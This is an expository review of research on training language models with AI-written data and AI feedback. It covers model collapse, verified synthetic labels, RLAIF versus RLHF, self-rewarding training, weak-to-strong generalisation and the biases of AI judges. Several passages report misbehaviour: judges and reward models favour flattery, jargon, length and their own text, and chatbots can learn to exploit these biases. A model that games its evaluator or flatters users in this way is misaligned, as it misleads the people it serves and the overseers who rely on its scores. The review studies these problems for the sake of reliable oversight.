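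Hodel and West acknowledge that group size is confounded with the amount of training data. A model in a group of sixteen trains on a sixteenth of the text in each round, and a smaller amount of bad text does less harm. A further test avoids this problem by holding the amount of data equal and comparing a pair made up of OPT-125m and GPT-2 with pairs of identical models. The mixed pairs did better. This fits the earlier point that a majority verdict from nine raters helps only to the extent that their errors differ. The result does not show that a closed group can keep going indefinitely, and the best group size was still increasing when the researchers extended the OPT-125m runs to twenty rounds.

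All these models are tiny by commercial standards, and larger models could be more or less vulnerable. In Hodel and West's experiments, single models with about 350 million parameters started out better than the smaller ones but then collapsed more severely. Liu and Han's eight models produced differing results under identical training. The experiments show that unchecked retraining can damage a language model and that bias can grow even when half of the text is written by humans. They don't provide a usable estimate of how fast a large chatbot would decline and, like the theorems, they don't account for developers' ability to reject a bad model.

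### What a checker adds

Suppose a labelling model is right 70% of the time, and a checker passes 90% of its right labels and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 labels, 700 are right and 630 of those pass, while 300 are wrong and 60 of those pass. The developer keeps 690 labels, of which 630, or 91%, are right. To raise the accuracy, the checker only had to accept right labels more often than wrong ones, without producing any itself, and the developer had to discard 310 labels.

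Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive how bad the labelling model can be before this stops working. Their answer for yes-or-no labels depends only on the two pass rates:

highest tolerable error rate = 1 / (1 + pass rate for wrong labels / pass rate for right labels)

For the checker above, this limit is 1/(1 + 0.2/0.9), or about 82%. At that error rate, equal numbers of right and wrong labels survive. With unlimited data, the new model learns the correct rule perfectly if the error rate is below the limit, because most surviving labels are right, and learns the exact opposite rule if it is above. With no checker, the limit is 50%.

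The jump from perfect to completely wrong is a result from an idealised setting. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that Feng and colleagues treat wrong labels as random noise, whereas a real model's errors come from what it has learned wrongly. If a labelling model consistently marks long answers as correct, and the checker has the same bias, the errors that survive checking will all favour long answers.

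Feng and colleagues also tested checking on a small model that they had trained on 200,000 solved examples to compute eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. It came within 1% of the correct answer on 20% of problems. The model could often produce a good answer without being able to pick it out. When the researchers looked at 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was within 1% on 60% of problems, but the candidate that the model rated most probable was right on only 19%.

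The researchers then trained new models on up to 10 million of the first model's answers, 50 times the original amount of data. Without checking, even the full 10 million left the new model worse than its teacher. Keeping only correct answers nearly doubled accuracy. The new model began to beat its teacher at a tolerable error rate of about 65%, which corresponds to a checker that passes every right answer and about half of the wrong ones.

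### A better writer can be a worse checker

In a language experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on one eighth of a dataset of 307,000 news articles with human-written summaries. The model then summarised all the articles, and the researchers compared several ways of choosing which of its summaries to train on.

The best method kept the summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. Training on the top eighth of them gave a better model than training on every human summary in the set. However, the method doesn't save labour, because it requires a human summary of every article. Word overlap was also the measure of success, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

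Llama-3, a newer model that writes better summaries than the one being trained, was a more practical checker, but training on its selections worked about as well as training on random ones. Llama-2 did better when trained on the summaries it rated most probable, and the resulting model outperformed its teacher. Feng and colleagues suggest that self-selection favours examples that are easy to learn, and that the additional articles brought in new information. The second point matters for AI labelling generally, because new real inputs can teach the next model something even when the labels add no human judgement.

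The Llama-3 result is evidence against assuming that the strongest available model will make the best checker. Developers have to measure the pass rates on a sample with trustworthy labels.

### Drift towards the checker's errors

Yi and colleagues study checking in every round, rather than just once, using the kind of regression that described house prices in the mathematical models. Their checker has its own estimate of the correct price per square metre and accepts a valuation within some margin of that price. The model's valuations scatter around the model's own price. The checker rejects more of them on the side away from its price than on the side towards it, so the average of the accepted labels moves towards the checker's price, and so does the next model.

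Suppose the true price is 100, the first model's estimate is 94, and the checker's price is 103. If each round closes a fifth of the remaining distance to the checker's price, the estimates run 95.8, 97.2, 98.4, 99.3 and 100.05. After five rounds the model is almost exactly right, and considerably better than its checker. By the tenth round the estimate is about 102, and with more rounds it approaches 103. A developer would do best to stop at round five, but could not tell that from the checker's verdicts.

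Yi and colleagues prove that the model converges to the checker's value if the number of accepted labels per round keeps growing. A stricter checker speeds up convergence but doesn't change the final value. Without a checker, nothing moves the model toward that value, so adding more data can limit the accumulation of random errors but cannot correct them. Even a perfect checker needs several rounds, because each round moves the model only part of the way.

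The image experiment in the same paper shows how much a good checker can contribute. The researchers trained a generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a checker rated most realistic. The generator reached 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real images. The checker had been trained on those 60,000 images, and its yes-or-no verdicts passed on much of the information in them. It also rejected too many harder-to-draw shapes, which limited variety. With weaker checkers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

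Yi and colleagues retrained the language model SmolLM2-135M, which is also very small, on its own news summaries for 15 rounds. Selecting summaries by their overlap with human ones raised the score for several rounds before it levelled off. Because the summaries were checked against human ones, the experiment could not show drift towards a flawed checker, which has been proved for regression but not tested for language models. With no checking, the score fluctuated around its starting value for all 15 rounds without getting clearly worse, which suggests that unchecked labels on real inputs don't always cause a rapid decline.

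### Cheap checkers for code and mathematics

Some tasks have outputs that can be checked objectively. A computer can run a model's sorting function on a thousand lists in a moment and check that the results are in order, or substitute a model's solution back into an equation. Feng and colleagues mention compilers, unit tests and stored solutions as natural checkers, as well as a system for olympiad geometry that verifies solutions with a logical deduction engine. In all these cases, checking takes far less work than solving, and the checker does not share the labelling model's errors.

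These checkers also have gaps. A set of tests may omit the empty list, and a program that fails only on that input will pass. A model can also reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, which a check of the final answer alone won't catch. But a programmer who notices a missing test can add it, and everyone will agree on whether the program passes.

Software can count an essay's words and confirm that its quotations exist, but it cannot run the essay, as it would a program, to find out whether the argument is good. The consequences of advice about leaving a job appear months later, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. On ethical questions, people may disagree about what would even count as a correct answer. The available checkers are therefore people, who are slow and disagree, or models that learned from people's earlier judgements. If Yi and colleagues' result carries over,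 repeated training on such material would move a chatbot towards whatever its checker favours, and people may have no outside standard for detecting the shift.

### Selection by preference

Checks on essays or pictures usually reflect a preference. The image generator Midjourney gives users four pictures per request, and they choose one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and developers can train new models on it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when this cycle repeats.

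They assume that people choose among the candidates according to the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to more than two options. Each output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much people like it. If people choose from a large number of candidates, and the next model learns the chosen outputs exactly, then

new probability of x = old probability of x × exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r) over all outputs

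An output with an above-average value of exp(r) becomes more common, and one with a below-average value becomes rarer. The next round applies the same factor to the new probabilities, so the effect compounds.

Suppose half of a chatbot's stories are conventional and half are unusual, and the conventional ones have a reward 0.5 higher. People choosing between the two would pick the conventional story 62% of the time. Each round of retraining multiplies the odds of a conventional story by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. After five rounds, 92% of the stories are conventional, and after ten rounds more than 99% are, even though people would pick the unusual story 38% of the time. With only two candidates per choice, the share of conventional stories grows more slowly, reaching 78% after five rounds.

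Ferbach and colleagues prove that approval rises each round by an amount at least proportional to the remaining variance in exp(r), so the process relies on variety among the outputs while also reducing it. In the end, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward. If several kinds of output tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions, so some variety can remain. Mixing in real data each round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the real distribution, and average approval still ends up higher than at the start.

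The collapse of the Gaussian chain came from random errors in small samples, but this narrowing happens even though the model makes no errors, so a larger dataset would not help. The proof assumes that preferences stay fixed, which may be optimistic if people come to like what they see most often. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model, and identifies drifting preferences and a loss of diversity as the risks. Its experiments include text from GPT-2, whereas Ferbach and colleagues tested only simple artificial data and small images.

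The same mathematics applies to a single run of RLHF, which in its standard form multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. Five rounds of selection among many candidates have the same effect as one run with β = 0.2. A chatbot can therefore become as narrow as a long chain of retrained models without ever training on its own stories.

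### Why chatbots' stories resemble one another

The technology news site 404 Media has reported that a stock character recurs in the stories of different chatbots. Researchers call a narrow range of output "mode collapse", a term that does not imply any training on model output. The recurring character is therefore not enough to show model collapse, which would come from training on AI-written text from the web.

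Zhang and colleagues, in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), trace the sameness of model outputs to human raters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports their finding that raters tend to favour familiar text, meaning answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would still reward the conventional answer, and collecting more labels would not remove the bias.

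*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's output too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, and has no inherent tendency to narrow it. By contrast, the paper cites earlier studies in which preference training reduced variety. The 2026 survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* also describes preference-based training as concentrating probability on a few favoured responses.

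The two explanations also differ on what remains in the model. A model that has lost rare answers through repeated training cannot produce them however a user asks. If preference training has only made them less likely, a different request might bring them out. Zhang and colleagues' remedy relies on this second possibility. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and picks one at random according to those probabilities.

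The stated probabilities may not help much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method that asks for them performed about as well as simply asking for all the answers at once, or worse. For the diagnosis, it matters more that a plain request for a list works. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o covered about 93% of the possible answers when it could give up to a hundred. That is hard to reconcile with a severe loss of rare answers, although simple questions are a much easier test than inventing characters.

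On balance, the evidence favours preference training as the main reason why a chatbot's writing becomes uniform. It explains less well why chatbots from different companies would share one character, because raters who like the familiar would favour a conventional character but not necessarily the same one. The companies may have trained on much the same web text, or on answers from the same teacher model, and either could spread a particular character without many generations of models training on model output. A developer could test this by counting how often the character appears in one model's stories before and after preference training. The training text is the likelier source if the base model already overuses the character, while the raters' taste is the better explanation if it becomes common only afterwards.

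## Training experiments that replace human feedback with AI feedback

Preference training teaches a chatbot to give the kinds of responses that its labeller, whether a person or a model, tends to choose. To test the effect of using a model as the labeller, researchers can train one chatbot on people's choices and another on a model's, then compare the two. The comparison depends heavily on who or what scores the chatbots. If the scorer is a model similar to the labeller, a high score may only mean that the chatbot has learned to produce responses that such models rate highly.

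### How a model labels a pair of answers

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used a Google model to label pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They gave the model a definition of a good summary, then a post and two summaries numbered 1 and 2. The model first explained which summary was better, and the researchers added this explanation to the prompt before asking for the number of the preferred summary. They recorded the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token, scaled to add up to 1, rather than just the model's choice.

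The order of the answers affects these probabilities, so the researchers ask twice, with the order swapped, and average the results. Suppose the model gives summary A a 70% chance when A comes first and a 45% chance when A comes second. The label is then 57.5% for A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on that label would learn to score A only about 0.3 higher than the other summary.

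Averaging a model's labels over both orders of the answers cancels its bias towards a position, but doesn't show which answer is better if the model chose by position alone. A model that always picks the first answer, for example, gives every pair a label of 50%. Lee and colleagues found that their largest labelling model chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so for 56%.

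Some developers have the judge grade the answers instead. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese preference dataset of more than 260,000 samples, using models to write both the prompts and the answers. GPT-4 scored the two answers in each pair for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, once in each order, and the answer with the higher average score became the preferred one. GPT-4 graded the answers in pairs because, in early tests, judges that graded one answer at a time often gave similar answers identical scores.

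### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless chatbot without asking people which replies were harmful. They started with a chatbot trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it would readily explain how to hack into a neighbour's wifi. They asked it to criticise its reply in light of a written principle and then rewrite it. They did this four times per prompt, drawing at random from 16 principles. They then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten replies.

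The fine-tuned model then wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. Another model, the feedback model, read the conversation, both replies and one randomly chosen principle, such as choosing the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigned to the two replies were used as the label, which worked much better than recording only which reply it preferred. When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the resulting chatbot gave more extreme replies. Bai and colleagues got better results by restricting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which limits the target gap between the two replies' scores to about 0.4.

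The reward model learned from 182,831 AI labels about harm and 135,296 human labels about helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of the comparisons. People also wrote the principles and 42,496 of the harmful prompts.

Crowd workers compared the finished chatbots and found that, at a given level of helpfulness, the one trained on AI labels for harm was less harmful than one trained entirely on human labels. But the workers who produced the older human labels had followed different instructions and tended to reward evasive replies, such as a flat refusal to discuss a topic. For the final comparison, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer harmless replies that engaged with the question and explained any objection. The researchers suspect that this change lowered the score of the chatbot trained on human labels.

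Some of the AI labels' advantage therefore probably came from newer instructions. The comparison doesn't show that the model judged harm better than people would have under the same instructions. The researchers also found that too much training against the AI labels made the chatbot overly harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts.

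### Human and AI labels for the same pairs

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels more directly. They took existing datasets in which people had chosen between two answers, and had the largest model in Google's PaLM 2 family label the same pairs. They then trained the smallest PaLM 2 model on each set of labels. Human raters ranked the resulting models' answers, with three people rating each of about 2,000 items. In the table, the baseline is the same small model before any preference training.

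| Measure | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When raters compared the two chatbots directly, they preferred the one trained on AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, a statistical tie. AI feedback did significantly better only on harmlessness. In summarisation, more than half of each chatbot's lead over the baseline disappeared after adjusting for length, because both had learned to write longer summaries. On a fourth dataset, neither kind of feedback produced a meaningful improvement after the researchers corrected for length. They estimated that, at 2023 prices, a label cost $0.06 from a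 model, including showing it each pair in both orders, and $0.67 from a person.

An AI judge had little influence on these results. A language model helped choose which saved version of each chatbot the raters evaluated, but it did so for both kinds of feedback.

The tie is surprising because reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels. On new pairs of summaries, the model trained on AI labels matched the human choice 74% of the time, compared with 79% for the model trained on human labels. For helpful replies, the figures were 68% and 76%. The extra disagreements may have mostly involved pairs so close in quality that the choice hardly mattered. The reward model trained on human labels may also have learned habits of the original raters that the final raters did not share.

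Another test with summaries also suggests that agreement with people is an unreliable guide. More detailed instructions and written reasoning raised the labelling model's agreement with people from 76% to 78%. Raters preferred the resulting chatbot 59% of the time, even though its reward model agreed with people less often than the one trained on labels from the simpler instructions.

### When the judge could have written the answers

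In Lee and colleagues' main trial, the labelling model was much larger than the chatbot. A developer with access to a stronger model could simply have it write example answers for the chatbot to train on. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference labels add anything to training on such answers.

Many open models at the time learned first from example answers by GPT-3.5 and then from preference labels by the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this sequence with several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. They had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of an older reference model, and preference training generally raised the share of the model's answers that GPT-4 preferred by more than 10 percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's example answers alone did as well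 or better for every base model. After that fine-tuning, training on GPT-4's preference labels added little or nothing.

One explanation is that preference training depends on the quality of the answers the judge compares. Sharma and colleagues simulated a problem with 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Training on preference labels for its own answers improved the student, but it remained worse than a student that copied the teacher, because the compared answers almost never included good ones.

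In the main experiment, GPT-4 scored the results with the same prompt it had used to label the training data. This should have favoured preference training, so the success of plain imitation is more convincing than it would be under a neutral judge. But AI judges can favour their own answers, and a model trained on GPT-4's answers imitates its style. Human raters would have helped to separate these effects.

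Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human feedback. People often find it easier to compare two detailed answers than to write one, but a model may need more compute to compare answers than to write one, because it has to read both. Sharma and colleagues' result also doesn't undermine the finding that human and AI labels performed equally well, since Lee and colleagues started both chatbots from the same baseline. But it does mean that a chatbot's improvement after AI feedback may reflect its weak starting point more than the value of preference labels.

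### A model that labels its own answers

Some gains from AI feedback occur without a stronger teacher. Lee and colleagues also ran a trial in which the judge was the same model they were training. It scored replies for helpfulness from 1 to 10 during training, and human raters preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. The judge could not write better replies than the original model, so the model must have been able to recognise good replies that it did not reliably produce.

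In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of self-labelling over several rounds and let the judge change along with the model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written example answers and 1,630 grading examples selected for agreement with human rankings. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a preference pair. They then trained the model on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference labels without a separate reward model.

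The first model in the table had learned only from the starting examples. The second and third followed one and two rounds of self-labelling.

| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4's grade for writing, humanities and similar tasks (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GPT-4's grade for mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
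| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Average length of answer | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but GPT-4 was the judge and the answers more than doubled in length. The authors also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and saw the same upward trend. This is reassuring, but the check was small and the authors had a stake in the result. The model got slightly worse on tests with fixed answers, which need no judge. Besides the decline in school mathematics, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 57.5% to 53.1%.

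Most of the improvement in judging came before any self-labelling. The human-ranked grading examples raised the model's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two later rounds added only 1.7 and 1.3 points. The method also relied on other models, since another chatbot wrote the new prompts and Anthropic's Claude 2 helped decide when to stop each round of training. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that such methods perform poorly in mathematics, and instead has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning.

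More recent experiments have tested what happens when the model's judgements are worse. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied self-rewarding training to Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions, using GPT-5 as the standard for both answers and judgements. At the start, the model's judgements of its own answers matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Three ordinary rounds of training raised the quality of its answers from 89.9% to 92.2%.

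The researchers then reversed some of the matching verdicts. When they reversed 5%, quality barely changed over three rounds. When they reversed 15%, which lowered the initial agreement to about 72%, quality fell by 13.3 points. They also ran a control that shared the first update with the 15% run but kept the judge frozen while the chatbot trained. After that update, quality fell by a further 12.8 points when the judge changed with the chatbot, but by only 0.1 points in the control. Most of the later decline therefore came from the judge getting worse as it trained on its own mistakes.

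Zhu and colleagues also degraded a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, without changing any labels, by favouring questions on which its verdicts differed most from GPT-5's. The quality of its answers fell from 88.6% to 39.9% in three rounds. GPT-5 scored all these results, so any fault that it overlooks would not show up in them. The comparison with the frozen judge is more reliable than the individual scores, because GPT-5 scored both runs in the same way.

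### Students that outperform their labeller

A student can even outperform a weaker model that labelled its data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. A small model stood in for the human supervisor. The researchers trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure was

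share of gap recovered = (student − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller)

If the labeller is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the labeller and the ceiling. GPT-4 typically recovered half of the gap on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. The share rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions.

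The student can do this because it learned much of how to perform the task from its original training text. The labels mainly indicate which task to perform. The information limit on self-labelling still holds, because the additional knowledge comes from that earlier training, not from the labels.

Burns and colleagues scored their students against correct labels, so no AI judge could inflate the results. But they also consulted correct labels many times while developing their methods, which a developer without them could not do. They held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks to limit this problem. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that success depends mainly on the weak labeller and the training objective. The labeller has to perform well on new examples and give realistic probabilities, and training has to stop before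 the student learns the labeller's mistakes.

The results were particularly poor on the task closest to AI feedback, which was predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT. Human supervisors may also be harder for a strong model to surpass than small models are. The strong model has been trained on a vast amount of human writing, so human errors may be easier for it to imitate than a small model's errors.

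### Dividing the work between people and models

A developer can also train on both human and AI labels. When Lee and colleagues added AI labels to a full set of human ones, the resulting chatbot was no better than one trained on the human labels alone. Mixing labels is more promising as a way to save human labour. Miranda and colleagues (2025) studied an arrangement in which people label selected comparisons and a model labels the rest.

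Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, build on this arrangement for users whose preferences differ. A labelling model estimates the probability p that a particular user prefers answer A. Several stronger models make the same estimate, and their average is μ. The expected error of the labelling model is then

μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If the labelling model gives 90% and the others average 90%, the expected error is 0.09. If the others average 40%, it is 0.49, so a human label is likely to correct more. The method also gives extra weight to users whom the AI labels represent badly, and to any group that the developer wants to prioritise. In one of the paper's settings, a question about a user whose preferences score 0.6 for accuracy counts about four times as much as an equally uncertain question about a user who scores 0.9.

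A chatbot trained entirely on the users' own labels predicted preferences better than one trained on AI labels alone. When users supplied 20% of the labels and a model supplied the rest, the chatbot closed 75–86% of that gap. Ding and colleagues therefore show that it matters where a developer spends a limited budget. However, the users were invented characters with synthetic preferences, so the study does not show that real people could safely label only a fifth of the data.

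*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a developer's account of labelling by people and models together, compares four labelling methods against a reference set that people had verified. On one of two measures, a model alone agreed with the reference labels 75% of the time, and people without AI tools 81%. Model labelling with human curation reached 87%, or 93% when the model also received relevant examples. The four methods ranked in the same order on the other measure. The paper also reports that models were more efficient and reliable than its human labellers on mathematics and programming. The test may favour methods that involve human curation, because people had checked the reference set. It also does not measure how good a chatbot trained on the labels would be.

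### From a constitution to a rubric

According to Lambert, developers use rubrics in areas where no checker can verify the answer, and use the same kind of AI judge to evaluate models. Some developers also publish the principles they want a model to follow, but principles alone do not determine a label, because someone has to decide how much each counts when, for example, helpfulness conflicts with caution. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, made these decisions explicit for Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Their academic experiment used three models other than Claude and does not describe how Anthropic trains Claude.

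The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the constitution into 329 rubric items, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty, and used 89 of them. The model to be trained scored candidate answers on each item and also ranked the answers overall. The researchers estimated from these rankings how much weight the model gave each item. They could then change a weight, select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and fine-tune the model on those answers.

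As in self-rewarding training, the model labelled its own data, but here people could inspect and correct the labelling standard. Gaebler and colleagues found that the estimated weights rewarded sycophancy, agreement with whatever opinion the user had expressed. After they penalised it, the trained models' answers depended much less on the user's opinion, even on topics absent from the training data. Increasing the weight on fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful. Another AI model, gpt-5.6-luna, scored the political-leaning experiments, so the measured size of those effects depends on its judgement.

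### Rare cases, disputed values and long chains

The trials scored by people reasonably support using AI labels to improve average quality over a single round, but average quality is a poor measure of rare failures. Raters in the trial by Lee and colleagues saw about 2,000 items. A fault that occurs in one reply in 10,000 would have only an 18% chance of appearing among 2,000 replies, and it would hardly affect the win rate if it did. A chatbot that writes a million replies a day would produce about 100 with that fault.

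Win rates can also hide disagreement about values. If half of the raters always prefer the chatbot trained on human feedback and the other half always prefer the one trained on AI feedback, the win rate is 50%, the same as if nobody could tell them apart. Lee and colleagues recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment.

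The chains of models in these experiments are also short. Yuan and colleagues trained on self-made labels twice, and Zhu and colleagues three times. A developer would see two or three rounds of improvement with either a good judge or a biased one, as the earlier example of a slightly biased checker showed.

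## Experiments on what a model inherits from the AI that labels its data

A labelling model that makes few mistakes can do more damage than one that makes many, if its mistakes are all biased in the same direction. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons, each with one clearly better answer, and the labeller picks the wrong answer 30% of the time, at random. The better answer still wins 70% of the comparisons of every kind, so a reward model trained on these labels still scores it higher, though the gap of about 0.85 under the Bradley-Terry formula is smaller than it should be.

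A second labeller makes mistakes only when the better answer is plain prose and the worse one is a bulleted list. In those cases it picks the list 80% of the time. If a tenth of the comparisons are like that, only 8% of its labels are wrong. But a reward model trained on these labels learns to score those lists about 1.4 higher than the better prose, and more labels from the same source reinforce the error. A chatbot trained against these scores can turn almost any answer into a list, so a fault in 8% of the labels may affect most of what it writes.

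### Lists, jargon and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured such biases using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. There were 100 questions for each feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in the pair were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges against the majority verdict.

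The reward models preferred the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time. This is poor evidence of a difference between models and people, because people liked the lists about as often and disagreed with the models on only about 15% of these pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half of the time. The LLM judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

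The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. Some of that disagreement must be random, since three raters will often split over two nearly equal answers. A better measure of systematic bias is the difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version, which averaged 20.5 percentage points.

The reward models' training data contained mild versions of some of these preferences, which the models apparently learned in a much stronger form. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. On the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

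Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on counterexamples. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer, and kept that answer labelled as rejected. This cut the average difference in preference rates from 20.5 to 10.0 points and lowered disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about 4 points for sycophancy and 5 for lists. The reward models had not favoured those last two features more than people did, so the counterexamples made them favour the features too little. A developer therefore needs human judgements to know which features to penalise.

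### Accurate judges that are easy to sway

An AI judge can be wrong because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because something irrelevant changes its verdict. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes by considering only verdicts that were initially correct. They then added one of 12 irrelevant cues, such as a confident tone or an invented citation in the worse answer, or a note that most people preferred that answer, and counted how many of these verdicts flipped.

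Among 18 judges and reward models, the share of flipped verdicts ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus, which was trained specifically to judge. Length, attractive formatting and answer order caused problems for most of them. Adding a statement of the writer's race to the better answer flipped 55% of one reward model's correct verdicts. The test did not include a neutral statement for comparison, so part of that effect may be a reaction to an odd opening sentence.

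Ordinary accuracy did not reveal these weaknesses. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 both picked the better answer in about 83% of the unaltered pairs, but the cues reversed 11.4% of one model's correct choices and 23.3% of the other's. Two labellers can therefore agree with people equally often on a typical sample even though one is much easier for a chatbot to exploit.

Zhou and colleagues also trained judges on flawed answers that displayed the cues prominently. For a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B, this training cut the share of flipped verdicts from 26.9% to 10.8%, while similar training without the planted cues cut it to 20.7%. For a reward model based on the same model, the share was 12.2%, compared with 33.3% after ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered pairs dropped slightly, from 77.0% to 75.5%.

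The retrained reward model was right on 80.5% of the altered pairs and 75.5% of the originals. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both. The retrained model may have learned to treat a confident tone or a citation as a sign of a bad answer, which would be a new bias in the opposite direction. Or the altered pairs may have been easier, because the researchers discarded those in which a strong model no longer agreed with the human verdict.

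### How much models favour their own answers

The bias that has attracted the most attention is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. The researchers did not tell the models who wrote each summary, and they averaged the results over both orders of presentation.

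Each model tended to prefer its own summaries. When two models compared their own summaries with each other's, the probabilities they gave to their own being better added up to more than 100%, so at least one of them must have been biased. For example, the sum would be 130% if GPT-4 gave its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gave its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's. Llama 2's choices are weak evidence of quality, however, because it changed its answer in 89% of cases when the order of the summaries changed.

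GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models' preference for that writing rose in proportion to their ability to recognise it. In another test, the researchers told the models who had written each summary but swapped the names. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary that carried their own name. The researchers took these results as evidence that recognition causes self-preference, but acknowledged that a correlation cannot prove it.

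A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. On pairs of mathematics answers where exactly one was correct, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer such mistakes overall because they gave fewer wrong answers, but they were more likely to choose the wrong answers they did give. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the problem.

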